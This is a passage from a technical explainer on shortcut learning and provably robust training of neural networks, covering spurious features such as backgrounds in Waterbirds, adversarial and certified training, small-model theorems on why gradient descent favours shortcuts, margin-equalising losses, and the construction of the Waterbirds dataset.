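# Training procedures that provably produce robust behaviour: from diagnosing shortcuts to guarantees

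## Shortcuts, robustness and the kinds of guarantee

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. A network that fits its examples will often do well on new examples from the same source, but it may not do well on inputs from elsewhere. In provably robust training, researchers design a training procedure and prove something about how the network behaves on such inputs, for instance that no small alteration of a given photograph changes its answer. The work grew out of worries that networks solve tasks through coincidences in the data, and that an adversary can change a network's output by altering an input almost invisibly. Papers on these two problems use the words "robust" and "guarantee" for quite different things.

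*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and could guess reasonably well by combining this with the hospital's overall pneumonia rate.

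### Shortcuts and stable features

A simpler illustration is the thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), where the task is to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Suppose each animal appears in 1,000 photographs, with 950 of the cows on grass and 950 of the camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the background, and outputs "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, is right on 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs, or 95%. It misclassifies all 100 of the others, which show cows on sand or camels on grass.

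The background here is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. The animal's shape is a stable feature, a property of the input whose relation to the label stays the same when conditions change. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the change of conditions explicit by assuming a family of distributions (a distribution is the probability law that generates the examples) across which the relation between shortcut and label varies. In the cow example, each distribution can be identified by the share of pictures in which the background matches the animal, which is 95% in training. If this share falls to 50%, the background carries no information about the label, and a classifier that relies on it drops to chance. If the share falls to 5%,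 that classifier's accuracy also falls to 5%. A classifier that relies on shape keeps the same accuracy as the share changes.

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights with the smallest average loss on the training data, where the loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. Minimising this average does not discourage shortcuts. A shape-based rule that is right on 93% of the pictures, whatever the background, is less accurate on average than the background rule. A trained classifier can still rely on the shortcut when a stable feature predicts the label perfectly, and one reason is that the shortcut can be easier to learn. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) models the cows and camels with data in which the animal's coordinates are a hundred times smaller than the background's, so a classifier needs large weights to rely on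 the animal alone.

Which patterns count as shortcuts depends on what people want from the classifier. Scenery is irrelevant to sorting waterbirds from landbirds, but Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that it becomes the relevant feature if the task is to classify birds by habitat. The field also has no agreed formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026); one approach defines shortcuts by their high accuracy on data from the training source, another by their lack of a causal link to the label. For proofs, the dependence on purpose is the bigger difficulty. If every cow in the training data stood on grass, the pictures alone could not settle whether "cow" meant the animal or the pasture. Anyone who wants to prove that a procedure avoids shortcuts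 must therefore state which relations may change.

### How researchers diagnose a shortcut

The background classifier also scores 95% on a test set from the same source as the training data, so overall accuracy on that set cannot reveal that it relies on the shortcut. One remedy is to split the test set by label and shortcut value, here into four groups, and report accuracy on each. The lowest of these is the worst-group accuracy, which is zero for the background classifier. Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds against land or water backgrounds, allows such a split. Researchers also test on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source than the training data, after removing or reversing the shortcut in it.

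Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 input coordinates. One coordinate gave the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, was ten times larger in scale and agreed with the label in 90% of cases. The rest were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data but scored below 40%, worse than chance, on a test set where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of cases. Its test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not, which shows that it relied on the shortcut. Using only the coordinate that gave the label exactly would have given 100% accuracy on both sets.

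A test for shortcuts can reveal only those that rely on a feature it varies. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same placement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the class. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would have worked too, and a test that moves the shapes without changing their size would not detect that rule.

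Inspecting a network can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to test for. Steinmann and colleagues survey many methods for doing this, including heatmaps of the pixels that most affect the output. In one of their cases, radiologists used such maps to judge whether a model for lung scans relied on side markers, arrows or image borders. In tasks that don't involve images, the shortcut may be a simple calculation. For example, a network that should work out whether two points of a graph are connected may only count the links at each point. Inspection can be exact in very small networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, split each neuron's incoming weights into a part along the shortcut, a part along the true signal and further components, and track the size of each through training.

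### Training against the worst permitted change

The second worry concerns changes that someone chooses on purpose. An image classifier can fail on a picture that looks, to a person, the same as one it classifies correctly. Before claiming any protection, researchers fix a threat model, the exact set of input changes against which they claim robustness. One choice lets every pixel change by at most 2/255, which is two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Write S for the set of permitted changes, θ for the weights and L(θ, x, y) for the loss on input x with label y. Ordinary training aims at

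min over θ of the average of L(θ, x, y).

The worst-case objective, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, study, is

min over θ of the average of { max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) }.

The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful permitted change δ, and the outer minimisation chooses weights that keep this loss small on average. If the inner maximum is small enough for an input, no permitted change to that input can make the network give a wrong answer. This maximum is hard to compute because a deep network's loss has many separate peaks as the input varies.

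Adversarial training replaces the inner maximum with the result of a gradient search. For each training input, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by the full permitted amount in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

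To test how close the search comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses were closely bunched, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs against the strongest attacks in their tests. They conceded that isolated, far more harmful changes could exist that the search never finds, and no number of restarts can rule them out.

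### Bounds from below and from above

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss, because the true maximum is at least as large as the loss at the altered input that the attack found. A verifier, a program that covers all permitted changes at once, gives an upper bound. Of the two main families of robust training, adversarial training lowers the lower bound and certified training lowers the upper bound (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*).

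Empirical robustness rests on the lower bound. It is the accuracy a model keeps under the attacks or test sets tried so far, and a better attack can reduce it. A certificate rests on the upper bound and proves that no change within the threat model alters one trained model's prediction on one input. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes the task in terms of the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. An input is certified if the smallest margin over all permitted changes to that input is above zero for every rival.

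Finding that smallest margin exactly is an NP-complete problem, and the known exact methods become impractical on networks of common size. Faster verifiers compute a provable lower bound on the margin instead, for instance by passing an interval for each value through the network. A "not verified" result from such a verifier can mean either that a harmful change exists or that the bound was too loose.

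Suppose an attack leaves 600 of 1,000 test images correctly classified, and a verifier certifies 450. The certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, is 45%. The empirical robust accuracy is 60%, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two. Training affects the size of this gap. Adversarially trained networks are generally hard to verify, as Melis and colleagues note, while training on an upper bound on the worst loss makes verification easier but often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The best recent methods combine the two approaches, and the quantity they minimise is then no longer a valid bound on the worst loss. This doesn't affect their certificates, because a separate verifier issues them after training.

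### Four meanings of "guarantee"

A certificate needs few assumptions, and none about how the network was trained. The verifier must be sound, meaning that it never certifies an input for which the threat model permits a harmful change, and the threat model must cover the changes that will occur in use. Some verifiers rely on random sampling, so they are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Anyone who has the weights can repeat the check and run it on new inputs as they arrive.

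A certificate can mislead because it covers only the changes that the threat model permits. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels by comparing the average colour of the background with a threshold halfway between green and beige. Changing each pixel by up to 2/255 moves that average by at most 2/255, so nearly every photograph gets a certificate. The certified accuracy could come close to 95%, but the classifier would still label every cow on a beach a camel, because the threat model doesn't include swapping grass for sand.

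A training theorem is a proof that a training procedure, under stated assumptions, yields a model with a given property, which may be undesirable. LaBonte and Muthukumar study inputs made of d plus and minus signs. The label depends on whether the first two signs agree, and the third sign is a shortcut that matches the label except in a small fraction λ of cases. They prove that, with probability close to 1, a two-layer network after a certain number of training steps is almost always right when the shortcut matches the label and almost always wrong when it does not.

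The theorem assumes this exact data model and ranges for the step size, the batch size, the initial weights and the number of neurons, all stated for growing d. It also assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log(d). Such conditions are hard to apply to a single finite run. For example, the number of neurons must be much larger than the fifth power of log(d), which is about 2,000 for d = 100, but the run LaBonte and Muthukumar use to illustrate the theory at d = 100 has ten neurons. Engineers can check the settings they control, and they can test the theorem's conclusion on one network by measuring its accuracy by group after training. They usually cannot establish whether real photographs obey a data model of this kind.

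Other proofs bound the expected loss, or risk, over a stated family of distributions. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) consider all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training distribution. This distance is roughly the average amount by which the examples of one distribution must be changed to match those of the other. They train on altered examples with a penalty on the size of the alteration, and use the same penalised loss to compute an upper bound on the risk. The efficient computation requires a loss that varies smoothly with the input, which excludes the widely used ReLU units because their response has a kink at zero. They warn that the full bound may be too large to be practical where security is critical. Later work, such as *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein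 Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), covers sampling error and adversarial changes together.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need much less: a loss with a known maximum and a sample from the original distribution. The network can be a black box. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance ρ, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a classifier with error rate e, and with a = 1 − ρ², their bound on the error after the shift becomes, leaving sampling error aside and for shifts that are not too large,

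e + 2a√(1 − a²) · √(e(1 − e)) + (1 − a²)(1 − 2e).

In the cow photographs, if the share of matching backgrounds falls from 95% to 50% and nothing else changes, ρ is about 0.39, and for e = 5% the bound is 50%. If the share falls to 5%, ρ is about 0.75 and the bound is 95%. These are exactly the error rates of the background classifier, so the bound cannot be improved without further information. But a shape-based classifier that also errs on 5% of the pictures, regardless of background, gets the same two bounds, although its error would stay at 5%. The formula uses only the classifier's error rate on the original data, and we cannot tell from that rate which feature the classifier uses. A user can estimate the rate from a sample, but must assume that future data will lie within distance ρ until those data arrive. Even then, the distance is hard to estimate for data such as photographs.

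A last kind of guarantee comes from the architecture and holds whatever weights training produces. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons. Elsewhere in the paper they say more cautiously that convolutions make location harder to use, and this fits most real networks. Shifting the input of a convolution shifts its output, so location is lost only if a later step pools over all positions. A final layer with separate weights for each position can still use location. We can check whether the network ignores location by reading its design, even before training, provided that the code matches the design and that effects at the image border do not reveal location. The guarantee is also narrow, because a network that ignores location can still use other shortcuts,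 such as counting white pixels.

A network's architecture can also provide certificates. Some networks have layers that limit how fast the output can change with the input, a limit known as a Lipschitz bound. If no margin can change by more than K per unit of distance in the input, an input whose smallest margin is m keeps its predicted class under every change smaller than m/K. Li and colleagues report that such bounds are loose for typical networks but can be tight for networks trained to keep them small.

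## Small models where training provably takes the shortcut, and changes that provably prevent it

Researchers can track every weight throughout training only in small models, mostly linear classifiers and two-layer networks. In these models, they can work out why a network learns to rely on a shortcut even though a stable feature would give perfect accuracy. They have also found changes to the loss or the training inputs that provably improve the outcome. These proofs use artificial data, so the practical value of each theorem depends on which of its assumptions researchers could check on a real dataset.

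### An XOR task with a shortcut

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's task, each input x is a row of d signs (+1 or −1), and the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two signs, y = −x₁x₂. The shortcut x₃ differs from y with probability λ, and the other d − 3 signs are random. Inputs with x₃ = y form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group.

XOR is harder to learn than the shortcut because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone carries any information about the label. The smallest network that solves the task optimally has four neurons:

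f(x) = ½ [R(x₁ − x₂) + R(x₂ − x₁) − R(x₁ + x₂) − R(−x₁ − x₂)],

where R is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. To use the shortcut, a network only has to output x₃.

The network in the proof averages a·R(w·x) over its neurons, where w holds a neuron's input weights and a is its output weight. Stochastic gradient descent with step size η trains both layers, using a fresh batch of examples at every step. In each neuron, a and the whole vector w start with the same small size θ.

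At first the outputs are close to zero, and each step changes a neuron's shortcut weight w₃ by about η·a·(½ − λ). Since d input weights share the total length θ, w₃ starts at about θ/√d, while a has size θ. After roughly 1/(η√d) steps, up to a logarithmic factor, w₃ therefore has the same sign as a in every neuron. From then on the two reinforce each other, and each step increases |w₃| by an amount proportional to η(|w₃| + θ). The weights along the stable feature follow a similar rule, but the constant term θ is replaced by one smaller by a factor of about √d, or 100 for d = 10,000. Both grow geometrically, but the shortcut has a large head start, so the network's answer is soon x₃ on nearly every input.

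*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a related condition, using an approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights. If α is the share of the majority group, the loss on minority examples rises at the start of training whenever the shortcut's strength times 2α − 1 exceeds the stable feature's strength. With α = 0.9, this happens when the shortcut is more than 1.25 times as strong as the stable feature. The factor ½ − λ in the XOR task is half of 2α − 1, so in both models the shortcut is learned faster when the minority is rarer.

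Most of the training run is still to come at this point, and the network could in principle correct itself. LaBonte and Muthukumar show why it does not. With two classes and a single output, the margin of an example is the label times that output. Nearly all majority inputs now have about the same margin m, and nearly all minority inputs have the margin −m. Each step changes w₃ by roughly

η · w₃ · (1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−m))),

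and for large m the bracket is close to e^(−m) − λ. The term e^(−m) comes from the majority inputs, which affect the weights less as their margins grow. The term −λ comes from the minority inputs, which the network gets wrong. As long as λ is smaller than e^(−m), w₃ keeps growing. The growth of the stable feature's weights also shrinks roughly like e^(−m), so they stay near their starting size. By the end of the run m is about log log d, which makes e^(−m) about 1/log d. This is why the theorem assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d.

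Theorem 3.2 of the paper covers a run of at most about log(d)/η steps. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), for some large constant C, the trained network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group. As d grows, majority accuracy therefore tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Margalit Glasgow had proved in 2024 that a network of this kind learns XOR from about d examples, times a power of log d, when there is no shortcut, but that much data is not enough when there is one.

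### What happens when the minority is less rare

The run at d = 100 mentioned earlier has too few neurons for the theorem. Its λ of 0.1 is also too large, because the theorem requires λ to be far below 1/log(100), which is about 0.22. The shortcut weights still rose exponentially and then levelled off, while the weights along the stable feature stayed small, as the theory predicts.

If λ stays constant as d grows, the bracket above reaches zero when m equals log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1. The shortcut weight then stops growing, and the minority inputs continue to affect the stable feature's weights. In simulations with larger λ, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons picked up the stable feature around step 500. These networks eventually classified both groups perfectly, but they still had the shortcut. Their neurons had split into two separate sets, one for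 each feature.

There is no full proof for this case. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse one idealised neuron that starts with the shortcut fully learned and a small weight s along the stable feature. With g = log((1 − λ)/λ), the stable feature overtakes the shortcut at time

τ = log(√g / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)g),

where time is the number of steps multiplied by η. For s = 0.001 this gives about 18 for λ = 0.1, 84 for λ = 0.01 and 570 for λ = 0.001. In this simplified model a rare minority delays the stable feature without ruling it out. The theorem is consistent with that, because it follows training only for a time of order log d.

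The analysis is relevant to methods that engineers already use, such as Just Train Twice, which stops training a first network early and treats its mistakes as a guess at the minority group. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this guess would be unreliable if training stopped before the shortcut dominates. Retraining only the last layer assumes that the network has learned both features, and the separate sets of neurons support this assumption.

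Someone who has labelled the shortcut in a dataset can measure λ, though not how fast it shrinks as d grows. Other assumptions are easy to check and usually fail, because real networks have more than two layers and ordinary training passes over the same examples many times. The proof also assumes one shortcut and one stable feature, but real images may contain many of each.

### Why a large margin favours the shortcut

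In the XOR task, the stable feature is more complicated than the shortcut, but Puli and colleagues prove that a classifier can rely on the shortcut even when both features are single coordinates and the stable one is always right. As in the earlier experiment with 300 coordinates, their inputs have the form (B·z, y, noise), where z is the shortcut, B is its scale, y is the label and the noise coordinates are independent normal variables.

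The logistic loss never reaches zero, so once a linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent can still reduce the loss by enlarging the weights. The direction of the weights then approaches that of the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This solution also puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example.

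A small example shows what goes wrong. Take ten training examples with B = 10, of which nine belong to the majority and one to the minority. Suppose for simplicity that only the minority example carries noise, of length 10, which is typical for 100 random coordinates. Let a be the weight on the shortcut, b the weight on the stable feature and c the weight in the direction of that noise. The margins must satisfy

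10a + b ≥ 1 for the majority examples,

−10a + b + 10c ≥ 1 for the minority example.

A classifier that uses only the stable feature has b = 1 and a = c = 0, with squared length 1. A classifier can also use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the noise of the minority example. With a = 0.1, b = 0 and c = 0.2, all margins are again 1, but the squared length is only 0.05. The exact minimum is close to this, with a ≈ 0.095, b ≈ 0.048 and c ≈ 0.190. At this minimum, the shortcut contributes 0.95 to the margin of a majority example and the stable feature contributes 0.05. A new minority example has different noise, so its margin is about −0.90, give or take 0.19, and the classifier almost always gets it wrong.

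The result depends on both the shortcut's large scale, which means that a small weight on it is enough, and the many noise coordinates, which let the classifier memorise examples with a small weight norm. Without noise, adding the two conditions gives b ≥ 1, and the shortest solution uses the stable feature alone. The example also shows that two kinds of robustness can conflict: the max-margin classifier is safer against small changes to these inputs than the classifier that uses only the stable feature, but it is useless once the shortcut reverses. Its boundary lies about 4.6 from the nearest training example, compared with 1 for the stable-feature classifier.

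In the full task every example carries noise, so memorising the minority examples also disturbs the majority's margins. The proof shows that if the weights on the noise coordinates are proportional to the sum of label times noise over the minority examples, each minority margin rises in proportion to d, while the disturbance to the majority margins has a spread proportional to √d. For large d, the gain therefore outweighs the disturbance.

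The theorem concerns n training examples, k of them in the minority. If k is below n/10, d is at least C₁·k·log(3n) and B exceeds C₂·√(d/k), then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then no better than chance. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

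The theorem holds for some constants C₁ and C₂ but doesn't specify their values. In Puli and colleagues' own experiment, k is about 100 and k·log(3n) is about 800, so d = 300 is large enough only if C₁ is below about 0.37. The share of minority examples is also at the limit of one tenth.

### Losses that even out the margins

A classifier that uses only the perfect stable feature gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove a converse for their linear task. If there are more training examples than weights and all margins are equal, the classifier uses only the stable feature. This is because equal margins impose one equation per example, a classifier that uses only the stable feature satisfies them all, and random noise rules out any other solution. The training set must also contain at least one minority example, because otherwise the shortcut is a rescaled copy of the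 stable feature.

The condition on the number of examples is essential. The small example above has three weights but only two distinct equations, and the solution with a = 0.1 and c = 0.2 gives equal margins while relying on the shortcut.

To push the margins towards a common value, Puli and colleagues use losses that fall as the margin grows up to some point and then rise. They test four:

- Spectral decoupling, an existing method, adds a penalty κ·f(x)² to the logistic loss.
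- The marg-log loss adds the slower-growing penalty κ·log(1 + f(x)²).
- The σ-stitch loss follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and its mirror image beyond it.
- The σ-damp loss multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, and then applies the logistic loss.

For spectral decoupling in the linear task, the theorem about equal margins leads to a guarantee for the whole training procedure. Each example's loss is lowest at one particular margin, about 1.18 for κ = 0.1. Setting the stable feature's weight to this value minimises the loss on all examples at once, and no other weights do. The loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a worse local minimum and, with a suitable step size, reaches this solution. The σ-damp and marg-log losses are not convex, so this argument doesn't cover them.

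Deep networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. Puli and colleagues tested the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the label is whether a celebrity has blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic and the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs. The number before each slash is for settings chosen with group labels on the validation data, and the number after it is for settings chosen without them. Correct-n-Contrast, like Just Train Twice, uses a first network to guess the groups and then trains a second one.

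| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
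| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |

All four losses beat ordinary training on every benchmark, and without group labels they also beat both two-stage methods. The smaller differences mean little because each entry averages only two runs, and the standard deviation reaches 9.4 points for ordinary training on CelebA with group labels. The best results still misclassify roughly one in five examples in the worst group, or nearly one in three for CivilComments, far from the perfect accuracy in the linear theory.

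Results from ordinary training on CelebA give some indirect support for the margin explanation. Worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. In the best run, both settings were high and the majority and minority groups had similar losses, about 0.4. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings kept the margins from growing apart.

Margins cannot fully explain shortcut learning, though. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that networks trained with squared error still learn shortcuts, even though this loss already pulls every output towards the same size. Adding the spectral decoupling penalty to it only shrinks the target outputs and leaves the decision boundary unchanged. This doesn't contradict Puli and colleagues' theorem, because in their linear task with more examples than weights, minimising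 squared error also produces a model that uses only the stable feature. The objection applies where those conditions fail, as they do for most real networks.

Engineers can count weights and examples, and if the shortcuts are labelled, they can measure the share of minority examples. They must judge whether a perfect stable feature exists. Hair colour may well determine the CelebA label, but Puli and colleagues note that some comments in CivilComments have ambiguous labels. The scale B is even harder to determine, because nobody can tell from a photograph how large the background is relative to the bird in the theorem's sense.

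### Relying on a shortcut without failing on new data

A classifier that has learned a shortcut does not necessarily do badly on new data. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) works this out exactly for a classifier with two inputs, a stable feature Z and a shortcut S, each +1 or −1. The classifier is trained to minimise the logistic loss plus a ridge penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

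Suppose first that Z always equals the label and S agrees with the label on most training examples. Li proves that the weight on S is positive but smaller than the weight on Z. The sign of the output therefore always follows Z, so the classifier makes no errors on any distribution, even one where the shortcut reverses. When S disagrees with the label, it only reduces the margin. This differs from Puli and colleagues' result because the two inputs have the same scale and there are no noise coordinates to memorise.

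Now suppose Z is sometimes wrong. Let γ be the fraction of examples on which Z is right minus the fraction on which it is wrong, and let ρ be the same difference for S. If ρ in training exceeds γ, however slightly, the trained classifier follows S on every input. Its error rate on new data is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is measured on the new data, while the rule that follows Z has an error rate of (1 − γ)/2.

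Li checks this with γ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.80 in training, so Z is right 77.5% of the time and S is right 90% of the time. If ρ falls to −0.30 in new data, the classifier's error rate is 65%, which is worse than guessing. If ρ falls only to 0.70, the same classifier's error rate is 15%, which is still better than the stable rule's 22.5%.

Anyone with labels for both features could measure γ and the value of ρ in the training data. The theorem also assumes that the errors of Z and S are independent, which can be tested by comparing how often S is right when Z is right and when Z is wrong. But whether the model succeeds or fails depends on the value of ρ in future data, which can't be determined by inspecting the trained model.

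### Why ordinary training leaves networks fragile

In a linear classifier, the largest margin goes with the greatest distance from the decision boundary, so gradient descent gives some protection against small changes to the training inputs, but it may not do so in a ReLU network. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) explain the difference using inputs that each have a single non-zero coordinate, in a different position for each input.

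Suppose a dataset has 400 inputs with 400 coordinates each. Every input has a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 20, in a different position. Half of the inputs are labelled +1 and half −1. One network has a neuron for each input, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron inactive on all the others. Every margin is 1, and changing an answer requires moving the input by at least 10. A second network has no biases and half the input weights. Every margin is still 1, but each neuron is exactly at its activation threshold on all the other inputs. A change of length 2.8, spread over the 200 coordinates of the opposite class, therefore makes 200 neurons slightly active and reverses the answer.

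The squares of the weights and biases add up to 804 in the robust network and 401 in the fragile one. Minimising this sum while keeping all margins at 1 or above therefore favours the fragile network. Earlier proofs showed that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, once it classifies all training examples correctly, converges in direction to a stationary point of this problem. Vardi and colleagues prove that under their conditions every such stationary point is fragile, at any network width. A single small change, added or subtracted according to the label, reverses the answer on every training example. They also prove that a sufficiently wide network can classify the same examples robustly.

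Their conditions concern the data directly, so we can check them. The inputs must have length √d, each class must make up a fixed share of the examples, and the number of examples must be at most (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)), where q is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs. For colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so the limit is 1,024 examples even if all the pictures are orthogonal. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of such pictures, has 50,000 training images. An extension of the theorem applies the conditions only to the examples with the smallest margin, but we can identify those only after training.

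In experiments with random inputs, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 examples, well beyond the limit. One small change still reversed the answer on all examples at the smallest margin, which made up at least 92% of the data. Width made almost no difference across networks of 100 to 8,000 neurons. However, the researchers trained until the loss was below 10^(−30), much longer than people train in practice. Both the theorem and the experiments cover only training examples.

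### How adversarial training changes what the network learns

Vardi and colleagues explain the fragility but offer no remedy. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) prove that ordinary and adversarial training on the same artificial data lead to opposite results.

In Li and Li's model, each input consists of P patches, like small regions of an image. Every class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v, which are perpendicular directions. A few patches contain u with large strength α, and the many others contain v with small strength β. All patches also contain random noise. Li and Li compare the robust feature to a cat's ears, which are easy to see but fill only a few patches, and the non-robust feature to faint texture spread over the rest. An adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε, which is enough to erase v from a patch but far too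 little to erase u.

Non-robust features predict the label just as well on new, unaltered inputs and fail only when someone alters the input, so they are not shortcuts in the sense used so far. Two solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, one using only u and one using only v, and the training procedure determines which one the network approaches.

The two-layer network applies the same filters to every patch. Its activation function is a ReLU smoothed near zero, where it grows like the cube of its input. Let U and V be a filter's weights along u and v. Early in ordinary training, each step adds to U an amount proportional to U² times the sum of α³ over the patches that contain u. V follows the same rule, with V² and the sum of β³ over the patches that contain v. In Li and Li's simulation, one robust patch has α = 2 and fifteen non-robust patches have β = 1, so the sums are 8 and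 15. Larger weights grow faster, so this moderate advantage is enough for V to far outgrow U. In a continuous approximation with equal starting values, V becomes very large by the time U has about doubled. The network then classifies the training data correctly, the gradient shrinks, and U stays small.

Adversarial training starts the same way. The attack is a single gradient step that lowers the score of the correct class. It is weak while the weights are small and strengthens as V grows. With ε = 1.2, it can eventually erase the non-robust feature, whose strength is 1, and V stops growing. The robust feature's strength falls from 2 to 0.8 at worst, so U keeps growing, though more slowly than before, and later overtakes V.

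Li and Li prove that, for sufficiently large d, ordinary training almost surely ends with good accuracy on unaltered test inputs and almost none on altered ones. The alteration that causes these errors replaces the correct class's v with another class's. It doesn't depend on the network's weights, which would help explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. After adversarial training, the probability that some change of size up to ε makes the network err on a new input tends to zero. This guarantee covers every permitted change, although training used only a one-step attack.

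The simulation went as predicted. Under adversarial training, the network soon reached perfect accuracy on unaltered test data but had zero robust accuracy. Around step 150 of 1,000, the non-robust weights levelled off, and the robust weights and robust accuracy began to rise.

Li and Li also ran experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The true u and v are unknown for these images, so the researchers altered the images to match the internal activations of a trained network. They used a network from ordinary training to make the non-robust versions and one from adversarial training to make the robust versions. They then trained new networks and measured their accuracy on each set. Ordinary training mostly raised accuracy on the non-robust versions, while adversarial training limited that accuracy and raised accuracy on the robust versions.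 This fits the theory, but the test is partly circular because adversarial training also defined which features counted as robust.

For the same reason, engineers cannot measure the strengths and numbers of the patches in photographs, and the proof depends on both. They can still test the conclusion with attacks, and it fails on colour photographs. If the theorem applied, accuracy under attack would be nearly 100%, but Mądry and colleagues' best network reached 46%. At least one assumption must therefore be wrong for such images and networks.

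*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a later theory paper in the same framework, cites work that traces the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data to memorisation. It also analyses students, which are networks trained on the outputs of a robust teacher network. It explains how a highly robust teacher can distort which features the student learns and so fail to make the student more robust.

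## Training for the worst-off group when the shortcut is known

The proofs so far depend on quantities that researchers cannot measure from a photograph, such as the scale of a shortcut. If they know the shortcut and have labels for it, they need only weaker assumptions. They sort the training examples into groups by label and shortcut value, then train the model to minimise the highest group loss instead of the average loss. The guarantee covers any change in how common the groups are.

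### How Waterbirds was built

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset from two existing collections. They cut birds out of the photographs in one collection and pasted them onto landscapes from the other. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have a matching background, which gives four groups:

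| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four group sizes in a different order, but Sagawa and colleagues identify the smallest group, 56 images, as waterbirds on land. In the test set, half the birds of each type appear on each background, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

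### Group distributionally robust optimisation

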